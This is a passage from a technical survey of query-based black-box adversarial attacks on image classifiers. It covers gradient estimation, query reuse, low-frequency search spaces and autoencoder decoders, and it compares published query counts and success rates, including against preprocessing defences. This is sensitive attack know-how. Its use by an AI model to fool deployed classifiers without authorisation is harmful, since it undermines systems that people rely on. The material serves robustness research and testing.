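Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, also proved that every method using pairs of noisy function values needs, in the worst case, about $d$ times as many steps as a method using noisy gradients, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Because this is a lower bound, a better estimator can improve the constant but cannot remove the factor $d$ for the whole class of losses.

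Few of these assumptions hold for an image classifier. The loss is not convex, so the first and last rows do not apply. It is not smooth either, because the gradients of a ReLU network and of the hinge jump at every kink. Slopes do stay bounded over the pixel range. The lower bound applies to the worst loss in a class of functions, so a particular network may be easier to attack.

Even where the non-convex convergence rates hold, they guarantee only a small gradient, not an adversarial example. An attack on raw probabilities can start where the loss is almost flat, so the gradient is already small at the first step, before the prediction has changed.

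### Accuracy for a given number of queries

Berahas and colleagues compared estimators by the number of directions each needs to keep the error below a fraction $\theta$ of the gradient's length (here $\theta$ is no longer an angle). The table shows the results of their formulas for 3,072 coordinates, with an error of at most half the gradient's length and, for the random methods, a 10% chance of missing that target.

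| Method | Directions sufficient |
|---|---|
| Forward or central differences | 3,072 |
| Linear interpolation | 3,072 |
| Random directions on the sphere | 890,000 |
| Gaussian directions | 1,150,000 |

Central differences take two queries per direction, and the other methods can use one plus a shared query at the current image.

The table's figures for random directions are loose upper bounds. For a linear loss, the error formula from the previous section gives about 12,300 directions, or four per coordinate. Berahas and colleagues also prove that, for a linear loss, fewer than about 4,500 Gaussian directions would miss the target more than 10% of the time. The true penalty is therefore probably a factor of about four, far below the several hundred implied by the table.

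*Linear interpolation* shows where the extra error comes from. It probes $d$ directions that need not be perpendicular, then solves a system of linear equations for the gradient that reproduces every measured slope. With Gaussian directions as the rows of a matrix $Q$, averaging the same measurements gives

$$\hat g_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{d}\,Q^{\top} Q\,\hat g_{\text{interpolation}}$$

The matrix $Q^{\top}Q/d$ equals the identity only on average. In any one draw it distorts the gradient, and a smaller probe step does not reduce this distortion. Interpolation avoids the distortion and can reuse some earlier measurements, but solving its equations takes on the order of $d^3$ operations in general. Interpolation also amplifies measurement errors if some directions are nearly parallel. Perpendicular directions are the safest choice and make the equations much faster to solve.

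As the gradient shrinks, errors in the computed loss also affect the random methods sooner. The guarantees hold only while the gradient norm exceeds a minimum set by those errors, and in this example that minimum is about 110 times as large for random directions on the sphere as for forward differences. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may still make progress when the gradient is smaller.

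An error of at most half the gradient's length implies a cosine of at least 0.87, and score-based attacks usually work with far less.

### Why crude estimates can still fool a classifier

The baseline attack of Cheng and colleagues in the previous section succeeded on full ImageNet images after 1,309 queries on average. Each query guarantees only $1/d$ of the decrease from a single exact gradient step, so 1,309 queries guarantee about 0.5% of it. The attack succeeded because it took much longer steps than those used to derive the guarantee, with distortion as a result.

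An attack with a generous distortion limit does not need to minimise the loss efficiently. It only has to push the image across a decision boundary. If the loss is nearly linear on the way, moving a distance $R$ along the estimate lowers it by $R\,\|g\|\cos\theta$, which depends on the cosine instead of its square. Suppose that the boundary lies a distance $a$ away along the gradient. An attack that combines $Q$ random directions in total, with $Q$ much smaller than $d$, then needs a distortion of about

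$$R \approx a\sqrt{\frac{d}{Q}}$$

Four times as many queries should therefore halve the distortion. For the baseline attack, which moved about 0.7 along the gradient, the formula gives a distortion of 10. Reducing this to 3 would take about 14,600 directions. The formula leaves out changes in the gradient during the attack, so these figures are rough.

The partial-sign experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is an extreme case of this trade-off. They took a single step of 0.05 per coordinate with only about 60% of the signs right, since they set a random 20% correctly and half of the rest were right by chance. The step still fooled Inception-v3 on more than 60% of the images.

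For a linear loss, the randomly signed coordinates cancel on average, so the step lowers the attacker's loss by 20% of what fully correct signs would achieve. A step of 0.01 with every sign correct, or about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale, would have the same effect. Undefended ImageNet networks are often vulnerable to changes of that size, which makes the result less surprising. Inception-v3 misclassifies roughly a fifth of ImageNet images without any attack. If Ilyas and colleagues did not remove those images first, the step caused less than the full 60%.

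If the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, a step along the signs of an estimate with cosine $c$ achieves a share $c$ of the possible decrease. Achieving 20% in one step thus requires a squared cosine of 0.04, which takes about 11,200 random directions on a full ImageNet image and 128 in a space of 3,072 coordinates. A gradient with a few very large entries would need fewer directions, because the estimate is more likely to get the signs of large entries right.

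### Least squares and what it leaves open

The attacker measures slopes along $q$ random directions but needs all $d$ components of the gradient, so infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. *Minimum-norm least squares* gives the shortest of them, which is the projection of the true gradient onto the span of the probed directions. For a linear loss, the squared cosine between this projection and the full gradient averages exactly $q/d$.

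Plain averaging has a squared cosine of $q/(q+d-1)$, which is almost the same as that of least squares when $q$ is small. With 100 directions, averaging's squared cosine is 0.04% lower than that of least squares on a full ImageNet image and 3% lower in a space of 3,072 coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues prove that least squares nearly agrees with natural evolution strategies, which average slopes along Gaussian directions, when there are far fewer queries than coordinates.

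They also use standard results on linear regression to argue that least squares is optimal. When $q = d$ and the measurement errors are Gaussian and equally large in all directions, it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. With fewer queries, it has the lowest variance among the estimators that fit the measurements exactly. Intuitively, the queries give no information about the part of the gradient outside the probed space, so if all directions are equally likely, zero is the best guess for that part.

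Ilyas and colleagues stress that the optimality result assumes no prior knowledge of the gradient. An attacker knows at least that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, which is a reason to search a smaller space, and that gradients at successive steps are similar. In attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between one step's gradient and the next. The optimality result covers a single estimate made from scratch, so it does not rule out gains from using information from earlier steps.

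An attack can carry its gradient estimate from one step to the next and correct it with new queries. On Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image, this lowered the failure rate from the 34.4% of natural evolution strategies to 30.4% under an L2 limit, a modest improvement, and from 22.2% to 11.6% under a limit on each coordinate's change. On the images where natural evolution strategies had succeeded, the mean number of queries fell from 2,938 to 2,421 under the L2 limit and from 1,735 to 1,214 under the per-coordinate limit.

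### Remedies that keep the same search space

**More directions** give a better estimate at each step but leave fewer updates for the same number of queries.

Making the directions perpendicular avoids measuring the same slope twice, but random directions in a large space are already nearly perpendicular. With four directions and 3,072 coordinates, it raises the squared cosine by only 0.1%. It doubles the squared cosine when there are as many directions as coordinates ($q = d$), so it is worth the extra computation only for attacks that estimate nearly the whole gradient.

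**Momentum** averages estimates from earlier steps and requires no extra queries. Suppose that the running average gives weight $\beta$ to the past and that the cosine between gradients $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$. As long as the estimates are noisy, momentum multiplies the squared cosine by

$$\frac{1-\beta^2}{(1-\beta\rho)^2}$$

For a constant gradient and the usual $\beta = 0.9$, this is the factor of 19 from the previous section. With the measured cosine of 0.9, it falls to 5.3, and no other $\beta$ gives a larger factor. The drawback is a delay when the gradient changes direction, which is why Adam is reset at the first success.

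**Control variates** subtract a noisy quantity whose average the attacker already knows. ZO-SVRG, which Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, is designed for losses that average over many terms, such as one perturbation for many images. It occasionally estimates the gradient over all terms at a stored point $\tilde x$. At later steps it draws one term or a small batch $i$ and uses

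$$\hat g_i(x) - \hat g_i(\tilde x) + \hat g(\tilde x)$$

Much of the noise from the choice of term cancels, as in the hard-thresholding method of Yuan and colleagues. An attack on a single image has no such noise. The attacker must also make extra queries at the stored point and regular passes over all the terms.

A single-image attack could still use the formula to reduce the noise from random directions if it had an accurate gradient at $\tilde x$ and used the same directions for the first two estimates. But if the gradients at $x$ and $\tilde x$ have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, the squared length of their difference is 20% of the gradient's squared length. Estimating that difference with 10 directions in 3,072 coordinates adds a squared error of about 61 times the gradient's squared length, so the attacker would do better to follow the stored gradient at $\tilde x$ without the correction.

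**Sign updates** use only the signs of the gradient estimate and move every coordinate by the same distance. This prevents one unusually large slope from causing a huge step, and it suits attacks that limit the change to each coordinate. However, taking the signs adds no information about the gradient. In an L2 attack, it lowers a noisy estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient by about 20% if the estimate's entries are roughly normally distributed.

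### Reusing past queries

Momentum reuses old gradient estimates, but an attacker can also store the loss values themselves. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, do this in a method called ZoAR. It keeps the $q$ directions and loss values from each of the last $N$ steps, $M = Nq$ in all, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{y_j - \bar y}{h}\,u_j$$

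where $y_j$ is the loss at the probe along $u_j$ and $\bar y$ is the mean of all stored losses. The ordinary forward difference subtracts the loss at the current image instead. Qiu and colleagues took the idea of an averaged baseline from reinforcement learning, where subtracting the average reward is a common way to reduce variance.

The best baseline is provably the mean loss over the probes. For a linear loss, this mean equals the loss at the current image, so the ordinary forward difference already uses the best baseline. Averaging helps only when the probe step is large enough for the mean to differ from the loss at the current image. The attack used to test the averaged baseline had a step of 0.5, which with Gaussian directions would move a typical pixel by about half its range. The results may therefore not carry over to attacks with small probe steps.

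A small probe step also makes it harder to reuse stored losses. If an old loss differs from the average by 0.01 because the image has changed since then, dividing by ZOO's step of 0.0001 produces a false slope of 100, whereas the true slope along a random unit direction on the bagel photograph was about 0.07. ZoAR's error bound includes this effect as a term that grows with the optimiser's step size and shrinks with the square of the probe step. Momentum avoids this problem because it stores slopes, each computed from losses at a single image.

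Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend the method to curvature in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*. Their method, ZoVH, estimates both the gradient and the curvature along the probed directions from the same stored losses, so the curvature needs no additional queries. It then adjusts the step accordingly. It stores only the loss values and the random seeds that regenerate the directions. The attacker must choose one more setting to keep the inverse of the curvature estimate stable. Query reuse also introduces bias, which can outweigh the lower variance near convergence, so the researchers suggest shortening the history there.

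Both papers test their methods by attacking small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and report the number of iterations until the first success. Their baseline, "Vanilla ZOO", is generic zeroth-order optimisation with ordinary forward differences along random directions. Despite the name, it is not the coordinate-wise ZOO attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2017, so neither test measures an improvement over that attack.

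The table converts iterations to queries. It gives ranges because the ordinary estimator needs one more query per iteration if the stated number does not include the current image. R-AdaZO and ZO-AdaMM are variants of Adam for zeroth-order optimisation.

| Test | Ordinary estimator, iterations | New method, iterations | Ordinary estimator, queries | New method, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoAR with R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 856 | 4,660–6,990 | 1,712 |
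| ZoAR with ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 1,100 | 13,060–19,590 | 2,200 |
| ZoVH | 1,629 | 403 | 4,887–6,516 | 1,209 |

With R-AdaZO, the averaged baseline alone cut the iterations from 2,330 to 1,240, and adding query reuse cut them to 856. Averaging past gradient estimates, which is close to ordinary momentum, did not help R-AdaZO, probably because R-AdaZO already smooths its estimates. With ZO-AdaMM, the same averaging cut the iterations from 6,530 to 3,690. In the later test, ZoAR with reuse took 538 iterations and ZoVH without reuse took 536, so estimating curvature helped about as much as reusing queries.

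These gains are large for methods that need no extra queries, but the tests are small. Each average covers only five or ten runs. Neither paper reports the distortion of the successful images, so some of the speed may come from larger perturbations. MNIST images also have only 784 coordinates, while an ImageNet image has about 340 times as many. Qiu and colleagues explain in their convergence analysis of ZoVH that reuse improves the constants in the bound but does not change the order of the rate.

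## Searching a smaller space by upsampling and low frequencies

The factor $d$ in those convergence rates counts the coordinates that the attacker searches, and an attacker can search far fewer coordinates than the image has. Instead of choosing all $d$ entries of the perturbation, the attacker chooses a short list $y$ of $m$ numbers. A fixed rule $D$, the *decoder*, then turns the list into a full-size perturbation. Chen and colleagues substitute $D(y)$ for the perturbation in the loss:

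$$\min_{y} \; \|D(y)\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x_0 + D(y),\, t)$$

The photograph keeps its full resolution, and only the changes added to it are coarse. To estimate a slope, the attacker moves one entry of $y$ up and down by $h$, decodes both versions, adds each to a copy of the photograph and queries the model on both images. Estimating a slope along a random direction works the same way, except that all entries of $y$ move at once.

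The pixels of $x_0 + D(y)$ must still stay between 0 and 1, but clipping the entries of $y$ does not enforce this. The attacker can instead clip the full-size image just before each query. Each entry of $y$ usually changes hundreds of pixels, so the loss still has some slope with respect to that entry even when a few of those pixels are at the limit.

### Two fixed decoders

The simplest decoder enlarges a small image. For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues start with a 32×32 grid of values in three colours ($m = 3{,}072$) and enlarge each colour channel to 299×299 by *bilinear interpolation*. Neighbouring grid points are then about 9.3 pixels apart, and each pixel takes a weighted average of the four grid points around it. For a pixel 0.3 of the way from the left grid column to the right one and 0.6 of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the weights are 0.28 (upper left), 0.12 (upper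 right), 0.42 (lower left) and 0.18 (lower right). If the values at those points are, in the same order, 0.010, 0.020, 0 and −0.010, the pixel changes by 0.0034.

Raising a single grid value by 0.01 changes a patch about 19 pixels wide. The change is 0.01 at the centre and falls to zero at the edges, with an L2 length of about 0.06. The slope along a grid coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of about 350 pixel slopes. This sum is about 87 times a typical pixel slope if the pixel slopes are all equal, and about 6 times if their signs are random. In the rough estimate for the bagel photograph, rounding error could reach 0.04, while a typical pixel slope is 0.07. The slope along a grid coordinate would be at least 0.4, so the same error matters much less.

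The other common decoder builds the perturbation from smooth waves. The *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a channel of $N \times N$ pixels as a sum of $N^2$ cosine patterns. The attacker searches only the $n \times n$ coefficients with the lowest frequencies and sets the rest to zero:

$$D(y)_{rs} = \sum_{0 \le j,k < n} y_{jk}\; a_j \cos\frac{(2r+1)\,j\,\pi}{2N}\; a_k \cos\frac{(2s+1)\,k\,\pi}{2N}$$

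Here $r$ and $s$ are the pixel's row and column, counted from 0, $a_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$, and every other $a_j = \sqrt{2/N}$. With $n = 32$ on an image 299 pixels wide, the shortest wave is about 19 pixels long, so the detail is about as fine as with the 32×32 grid.

The constants $a_j$ make the patterns orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length 1, so the distortion is the length of $y$. But each coefficient changes the whole channel, so ZOO's importance sampling, which samples some regions of the image more often than others, has no use here.

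### When a smaller space pays

The perturbations that an orthonormal decoder can produce form an $m$-dimensional subspace. Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in it. Probes inside the subspace do not respond to the rest of the gradient. For the part they do respond to, the earlier formula holds with $m$ in place of $d$, so an average over $q$ random directions has an effective squared cosine of $q/(q+m-1)$ with that part. That part has a squared cosine of $\rho$ with the full gradient. Since the estimate itself lies in the subspace, the two factors multiply:

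$$\frac{\rho\, q}{q + m - 1}$$

Cheng and colleagues prove a general theorem for random directions that gives the same result. The table compares the full ImageNet image with a space of 3,072 coordinates for two assumed values of $\rho$.

| Directions $q$ | Full image | 3,072 coordinates, $\rho$ = 5% | 3,072 coordinates, $\rho$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000037 | 0.000016 | 0.000081 |
| 100 | 0.00037 | 0.0016 | 0.0079 |
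| 3,072 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 268,203 | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.247 |

With one direction, the comparison is between $\rho/m$ and $1/d$, so the smaller space is better if $\rho$ exceeds $m/d$, which is about 1.1% here. This is a much weaker condition than the sparsity that ZORO needs, but the subspace has to be well chosen. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *QEBA*, which presents an attack that uses only predicted labels, that a randomly chosen subspace does not help. Its share of the gradient's squared length is about $m/d$, so it does no better than the full space.

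With many directions, $\rho$ limits the accuracy of the subspace estimate, which can only approach the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. Searching the full image gives a better estimate above about 85,000 directions per estimate when $\rho = 25\%$, and above about 11,000 when $\rho = 5\%$. Score-based attacks normally use far fewer.

The ceiling also raises the minimum distortion. If the loss is linear and the decision boundary lies a distance $a$ away along the gradient, the nearest adversarial example inside the subspace is $a/\sqrt{\rho}$ away. At $\rho = 25\%$, the minimum distortion is twice as large, however many queries the attacker makes.

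This calculation changes for bilinear enlargement because its patches overlap. Two neighbouring patches have a cosine of about 0.25, so the decoder lengthens some combinations of grid values more than others. The smoothest patterns get about 2.25 times the average squared length, and a fine checkerboard of alternating grid values gets about a quarter of it. Decoding a random direction in $y$ therefore gives a perturbation weighted toward smooth patterns, even within the subspace. This weighting helps when there are few directions and the gradient is also smooth, but with many directions it lowers the ceiling somewhat below $\rho$, because averaging does not remove the uneven weights. The attacker also has to measure the distortion on the decoded perturbation, because the overlap means it can no longer be read from the length of $y$.

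Ilyas and colleagues avoid the overlap by copying each value from the smaller space into its own square tile of pixels. These tiles are orthonormal once scaled to length 1.

### How much of the gradient is smooth?

Ilyas and colleagues tested local similarity. They computed exact gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images, replaced each gradient by its averages over square tiles, and measured the cosine between the two. Averaging over tiles is the same as projecting onto the tile subspace, so the square of that cosine is $\rho$. They describe the cosine as relatively high even for large tiles.

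Li and colleagues report that, using one-sixteenth of the dimensions, their attack could capture a component of the gradient half as long as the full gradient. That component accounts for 25% of the gradient's squared length, four times the break-even value.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) provide indirect evidence in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on 224×224-pixel ImageNet images, but let it change only the lowest cosine frequencies. The last column converts their mean squared errors into L2 distortion relative to the unrestricted attack.

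| Frequencies kept | Dimensions | Share of the image's dimensions | Success rate | Relative L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 28×28×3 | 2,352 | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 14×14×3 | 588 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 2.4 |
| 7×7×3 | 147 | 0.1% | 56.0% | 2.4 |

If the loss were linear, a factor of 1.6 in distortion would mean $\rho \approx 40\%$ in 1.6% of the dimensions. This is a rough estimate, because a white-box attack can move towards points where the restricted gradient is more useful, but 40% is far above the break-even point. In the smallest space, the attack failed on almost half the images even with exact gradients, so more queries would probably not have helped a score-based attack there.

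Guo and colleagues also added random noise of fixed length to 1,000 images. Noise from the 28×28 space or one close to it fooled the network most often, and noise from the full image space fooled it least often.

### Savings in actual attacks

The formula predicts larger savings than attackers have usually found. Cheng and colleagues ran their baseline with 50 random directions per step, both on the full image and in a 50×50×3 tile space. Searching the tile space reduced the mean number of queries from 1,309 to 910 on Inception-v3 and from 749 to 372 on VGG-16. The success rate on Inception-v3 rose from 97.7% to 99.1%.

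The number of queries does not fall further because the attack takes steps of fixed length, so the number of steps depends on the cosine, not its square. A share of 25% would cut the queries on Inception-v3 about threefold. The observed cut corresponds to a share of about 6%, still twice the break-even value for that space. The true share may be higher, because the mean query count for the smaller space includes some hard images on which the full-space attack failed.

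Other tests also found savings of varying size:

- Ilyas and colleagues added tiles of 6×6 pixels to their attack that carries gradient estimates from step to step. Under the L2 limit on Inception-v3, this cut the failure rate from 30.4% to 15.5% and the mean number of queries from 2,690 to 1,858.
- Guo and colleagues restricted natural evolution strategies to low frequencies and needed about half as many queries. For an attack that sees only predicted labels, the reduction was about fourfold.
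- *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports a saving of only 9.6% on VGG-16 from adding a low-frequency restriction to existing attacks.

Searching a smaller space does not always help. On VGG-16 under the L2 limit, Ilyas and colleagues' attack with both tiles and carried-over gradients failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for plain natural evolution strategies. The researchers had tuned the attack's settings for Inception-v3 and did not adjust them for VGG-16, so the tiles may not have caused the higher failure rate.

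Attackers still use the cosine space. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws all its probes from low frequencies, with a reduction factor of 4. This score-based attack estimates gradients at the decision boundary and follows the boundary towards the original image. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, it forced a chosen class in 71.6% of attempts with 10,000 queries and an L2 limit of 4. Square Attack, which tries random square blocks of change and keeps those that help, succeeded in 35.5%. In untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries and the same limit, both succeeded about 75% of the time. The methods differ in much more than the search space, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the low frequencies contributed.

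### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions?

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether low frequencies help only because they make the search space smaller. Every test used the same number of cosine components, taken from the low, middle or high frequencies, or at random. Low frequencies always worked best on ImageNet, so the smaller search space does not fully explain their advantage. Resizing the perturbation with bilinear interpolation gave much the same results as keeping low frequencies.

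Their results look less favourable when compared with an unrestricted attack. Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies lowered the success rate against an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, where they attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, the restriction only lowered the success rate, from 54.6% with all 32×32 frequencies to 46.4% with 16×16 and 26.5% with 4×4.

These were white-box attacks and attacks through other models, all with exact gradients. An exact gradient is the limit of an estimate from very many directions, where $\rho$ acts only as a ceiling. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured how much the restriction weakens an attack, but not how much it helps an attacker who must estimate the gradient. Still, the possible gain on CIFAR-10 is small. Keeping 16×16×3 of its 3,072 coordinates helps only if they hold more than 25% of the gradient's squared length, and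 can improve the squared cosine at most fourfold.

The low-frequency attack often beat the unrestricted one against defended ImageNet networks. Several of these defences smooth, denoise or resize the image before classifying it, which removes or scrambles fine detail but leaves broad changes mostly intact. Adversarial training also seems to have given little protection against low-frequency attacks.

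Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with score-based attacks on three defences that preprocess the image. The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Full image | 50×50×3 tile space |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.5% | 54.9% |
| Trained denoiser | 50.3% | 83.7% |

A tester who probes such a defence only along full-image directions could therefore overestimate its robustness considerably.

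Low-frequency perturbations can also be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that they were visible when each coordinate could change by at most 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, while unrestricted perturbations under the same limit were not. Images with the same measured distortion may therefore look quite different if one comes from a coarse search space and the other from a full-image attack.

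### Enlarging the space during the attack

A large space probably contains an adversarial example but takes longer to search than a small one, which may contain none. ZOO's *hierarchical attack* starts with a small space and enlarges it when the loss has almost stopped falling. It keeps its progress by resizing the current grid, say from 32×32 to 64×64, and continuing from there.

Enlarging a bilinear grid can change the perturbation slightly, because the new grid points may not line up with the old ones. Adding cosine coefficients leaves the perturbation unchanged, because the new coefficients start at zero.

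Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on the bagel photograph because their untargeted attack in the 32×32 space had failed on it. They made the task harder by making "grand piano" the target label. They fixed the schedule in advance.

| Iterations | Grid | Coordinates | Queries | Mean draws per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 32×32×3 | 3,072 | 512,000 | 83 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 64×64×3 | 12,288 | 2,048,000 | 83 |
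| 10,001–20,000 | 128×128×3 | 49,152 | 2,560,000 | 26 |

The query counts are calculated assuming 256 queries per iteration. Even the largest grid has fewer than a fifth as many coordinates as the image. The whole run took 5.1 million queries and about 260 minutes on one graphics processor.

The first success took about 3.9 million queries, enough to estimate about seven full gradients using two-sided differences for every pixel. By then, the score for "bagel" had dropped to about 0.6% and the score for "grand piano" had risen to just above that, which was enough to rank first among 1,000 classes. The optimiser used the remaining iterations to reduce the distortion.

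Chen and colleagues then repeated the run, leaving out one technique at a time.

| Version | First success, iteration | First success, queries | Final L2 distortion | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.425 | 11.7 |
| No hierarchical attack | none | none | – | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 4.46 million | 3.635 | 13.2 |
| No Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.90 million | 3.479 | 12.1 |

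Removing the hierarchy made by far the largest difference. After 20,000 iterations the loss had fallen only from 120 to 62.4. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, so this run probably used a large grid from the start. The loss was still falling very slowly, so the attack might have succeeded eventually.

All four rows come from one photograph and one target class. The coordinates are drawn at random, so a second run with the same settings could easily have succeeded hundreds of iterations earlier or later. The gap of 2,176 iterations for importance sampling may be partly luck. The failure without the hierarchy is harder to attribute to luck, but it does not show that the schedule was good. The attack succeeded 5,227 iterations after the last enlargement, and no run tested whether the 64×64 grid would have been enough with the same extra queries.

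### Recognising a space that is too small

If the search space is too small, the loss typically falls quickly and then levels off while the hinge is still above zero. If the space is too large, the loss keeps falling but very slowly, as in the run without the hierarchy. A plateau can also occur because the constant $c$ is too low, rounding has reduced the estimated slopes to zero, or the scores themselves are flat.

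A tester who has the weights can find out why a score-based attack fails in a subspace by running a white-box attack restricted to the same subspace, as Guo and colleagues did. If the white-box attack also fails, even with exact gradients, the space is probably too small. If it succeeds, the problem is the gradient estimates or the number of queries. The tester can also compute $\rho$ directly. For a cosine space, this means transforming the exact gradient and dividing the sum of the squared coefficients that are kept by the sum of all the squared coefficients.

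Without the weights, a few slopes along random directions give an estimate. The squared slope along a random unit direction averages $\|g\|^2/d$ in the full image and $\rho\|g\|^2/m$ in an orthonormal subspace. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\rho \approx \frac{m}{d} \cdot \frac{\text{mean squared slope inside the subspace}}{\text{mean squared slope in the full image}}$$

Cheng and colleagues estimate the gradient's length from mean squared slopes in this way, with only ten directions. Testing fifty directions in each space would take 101 queries, less than half as many as one ZOO iteration uses, and would leave an error of roughly 30% in $\rho$.

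The tester can use the same measurement to decide when to enlarge the grid. With few directions per estimate, the squared cosine is proportional to the mean squared slope, so it is worth moving to a larger space once random unit directions there have a higher mean squared slope than those in the current space. This usually happens late, because the slopes in the current space shrink as the attack progresses. If the slopes are close to zero in both spaces, enlarging the grid will not help. For a bilinear grid, the tester must scale each direction to length 1 after decoding it, or the comparison will mostly reflect the size of the patches.

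Attackers can also try several sizes on each image. In their label-only attack, Guo and colleagues start runs in spaces with a quarter to a thirty-second of the frequencies per side, and repeatedly drop the less successful half of the runs. This fits the size to each image, but the queries used by the dropped runs count towards the total. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes a later label-only attack, PSBA, that instead searches for the best scale step by step as it runs.

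## Learned decoders for the perturbation

Bilinear enlargement and the cosine transform use the same patterns for every dataset. An attacker can instead fit the decoder to data, hoping that a search space of the same size will contain more useful perturbations. AutoZOOM does this with the decoder of an *autoencoder*, which gives the method the "Auto" in its name.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent vector*, and the decoder $D$ turns that list back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average reconstruction error over $N$ images, which need no labels:

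$$\min_{E,\,D} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|_2^2$$

Tu and colleagues use the result as follows.

1. They train the autoencoder offline, without querying the target.
2. They set the encoder aside and keep the decoder.
3. The decoder then takes the place of bilinear enlargement: the attack searches over a latent vector $y$ and adds $D(y)$ to the original photograph.

The photograph never passes through the autoencoder, which matters because the reconstructions are rough. The mean squared error in training on ImageNet was 0.0102, so with intensities between 0 and 1, a typical reconstruction is at an L2 distance of about 52 from its original. ZOO's final perturbation of the bagel photograph had an L2 norm of 3.4.

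### What the ImageNet decoder can express

The ImageNet autoencoder is small. Its encoder shrinks the image from 299×299 to 128×128 pixels and then alternates convolutions, which compute each output from a 3×3 neighbourhood, with steps that halve the grid. The latent vector has 32×32×3 entries, the same 3,072 coordinates as ZOO's smallest grid. The decoder applies a convolution with 16 filters, doubles the grid by copying each value, applies a second convolution with 16 filters, enlarges the result bilinearly to 299×299 and ends with a convolution that produces three colours. (The published listing probably omits one doubling step, because the bilinear step starts from 128×128 and a single doubling only reaches 64×64.)

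The three listed convolutions have about 3,200 weights in total, and each output pixel depends on a patch of at most about 5×5 latent positions, compared with 2×2 for bilinear enlargement. The decoder is therefore closer to a learned form of interpolation than to a network that can generate objects.

The decoder's locality weakens the argument for using it. Tu and colleagues start from an earlier observation that successful perturbations often contain a faint "shadow" in the shape of the target class. They reason that a decoder trained to reconstruct photographs should help produce such shadows. But a decoder this local can store only edges and textures, not the outline of an object such as a grand piano. The outline has to come from the latent grid, and a bilinear grid can produce the same coarse outline.

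The training objective is also only loosely related to the attack, for the same reason as with principal components of photographs. Most variation in photographs is smooth, so a decoder fitted to them should produce mostly smooth patterns, much like those from bilinear enlargement.

### The starting perturbation

A learned decoder, unlike a fixed one, may turn a latent vector of zeros into a nonzero perturbation. Convolutions usually add a constant, the *bias*, to each output. If the biases do not cancel, $D(0)$ is a nearly uniform tint with somewhat different values near the edges, so an attack that starts at $y = 0$ starts from a tinted photograph. A tint of 0.01 on every coordinate of an ImageNet image has an L2 length of about 5.2, which is greater than that of the final perturbation of the bagel.

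The formula in the AutoZOOM paper adds $D(y)$ without subtracting $D(0)$, the decoder's output for a vector of zeros. The *Autozoom Attack* code supplies the encoder and decoder as separate files, so a tester can load the decoder and compute $D(0)$ before making any queries. If $D(0)$ is not zero, using $D(y) - D(0)$ as the perturbation ensures that $y = 0$ leaves the image unchanged.

A recent attack that sees only predicted labels has a similar correction built in. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, encode the original photograph as $z_s$ and query

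$$x_0 + D(z) - D(z_s)$$

The perturbation is exactly zero at $z = z_s$. The search also starts from the code of a real photograph, the kind of input the decoder was trained on, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike any of its training inputs.

### Learned against bilinear

Tu and colleagues compared the two decoders in search spaces of equal size. The table shows targeted attacks with a starting constant of 10. The last column gives the mean distortion per pixel at the first success.

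| Dataset, search space | Decoder | Queries, first success | Queries, within the distortion limit | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 14×14 | Bilinear | 612 | 4,729 | 0.00467 |
| | Learned | 510 | 4,855 | 0.00467 |
| CIFAR-10, 8×8×3 | Bilinear | 624 | 835 | 0.00091 |
| | Learned | 259 | 991 | 0.00115 |
| ImageNet, 32×32×3 | Bilinear | 14,229 | 15,064 | 0.000126 |
| | Learned | 13,525 | 14,915 | 0.000136 |

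The learned decoder reached its first success with 17% fewer queries on MNIST, 58% fewer on CIFAR-10 and 5% fewer on ImageNet than the bilinear decoder. When the image also had to meet the distortion limit, the learned decoder needed more queries than the bilinear one on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

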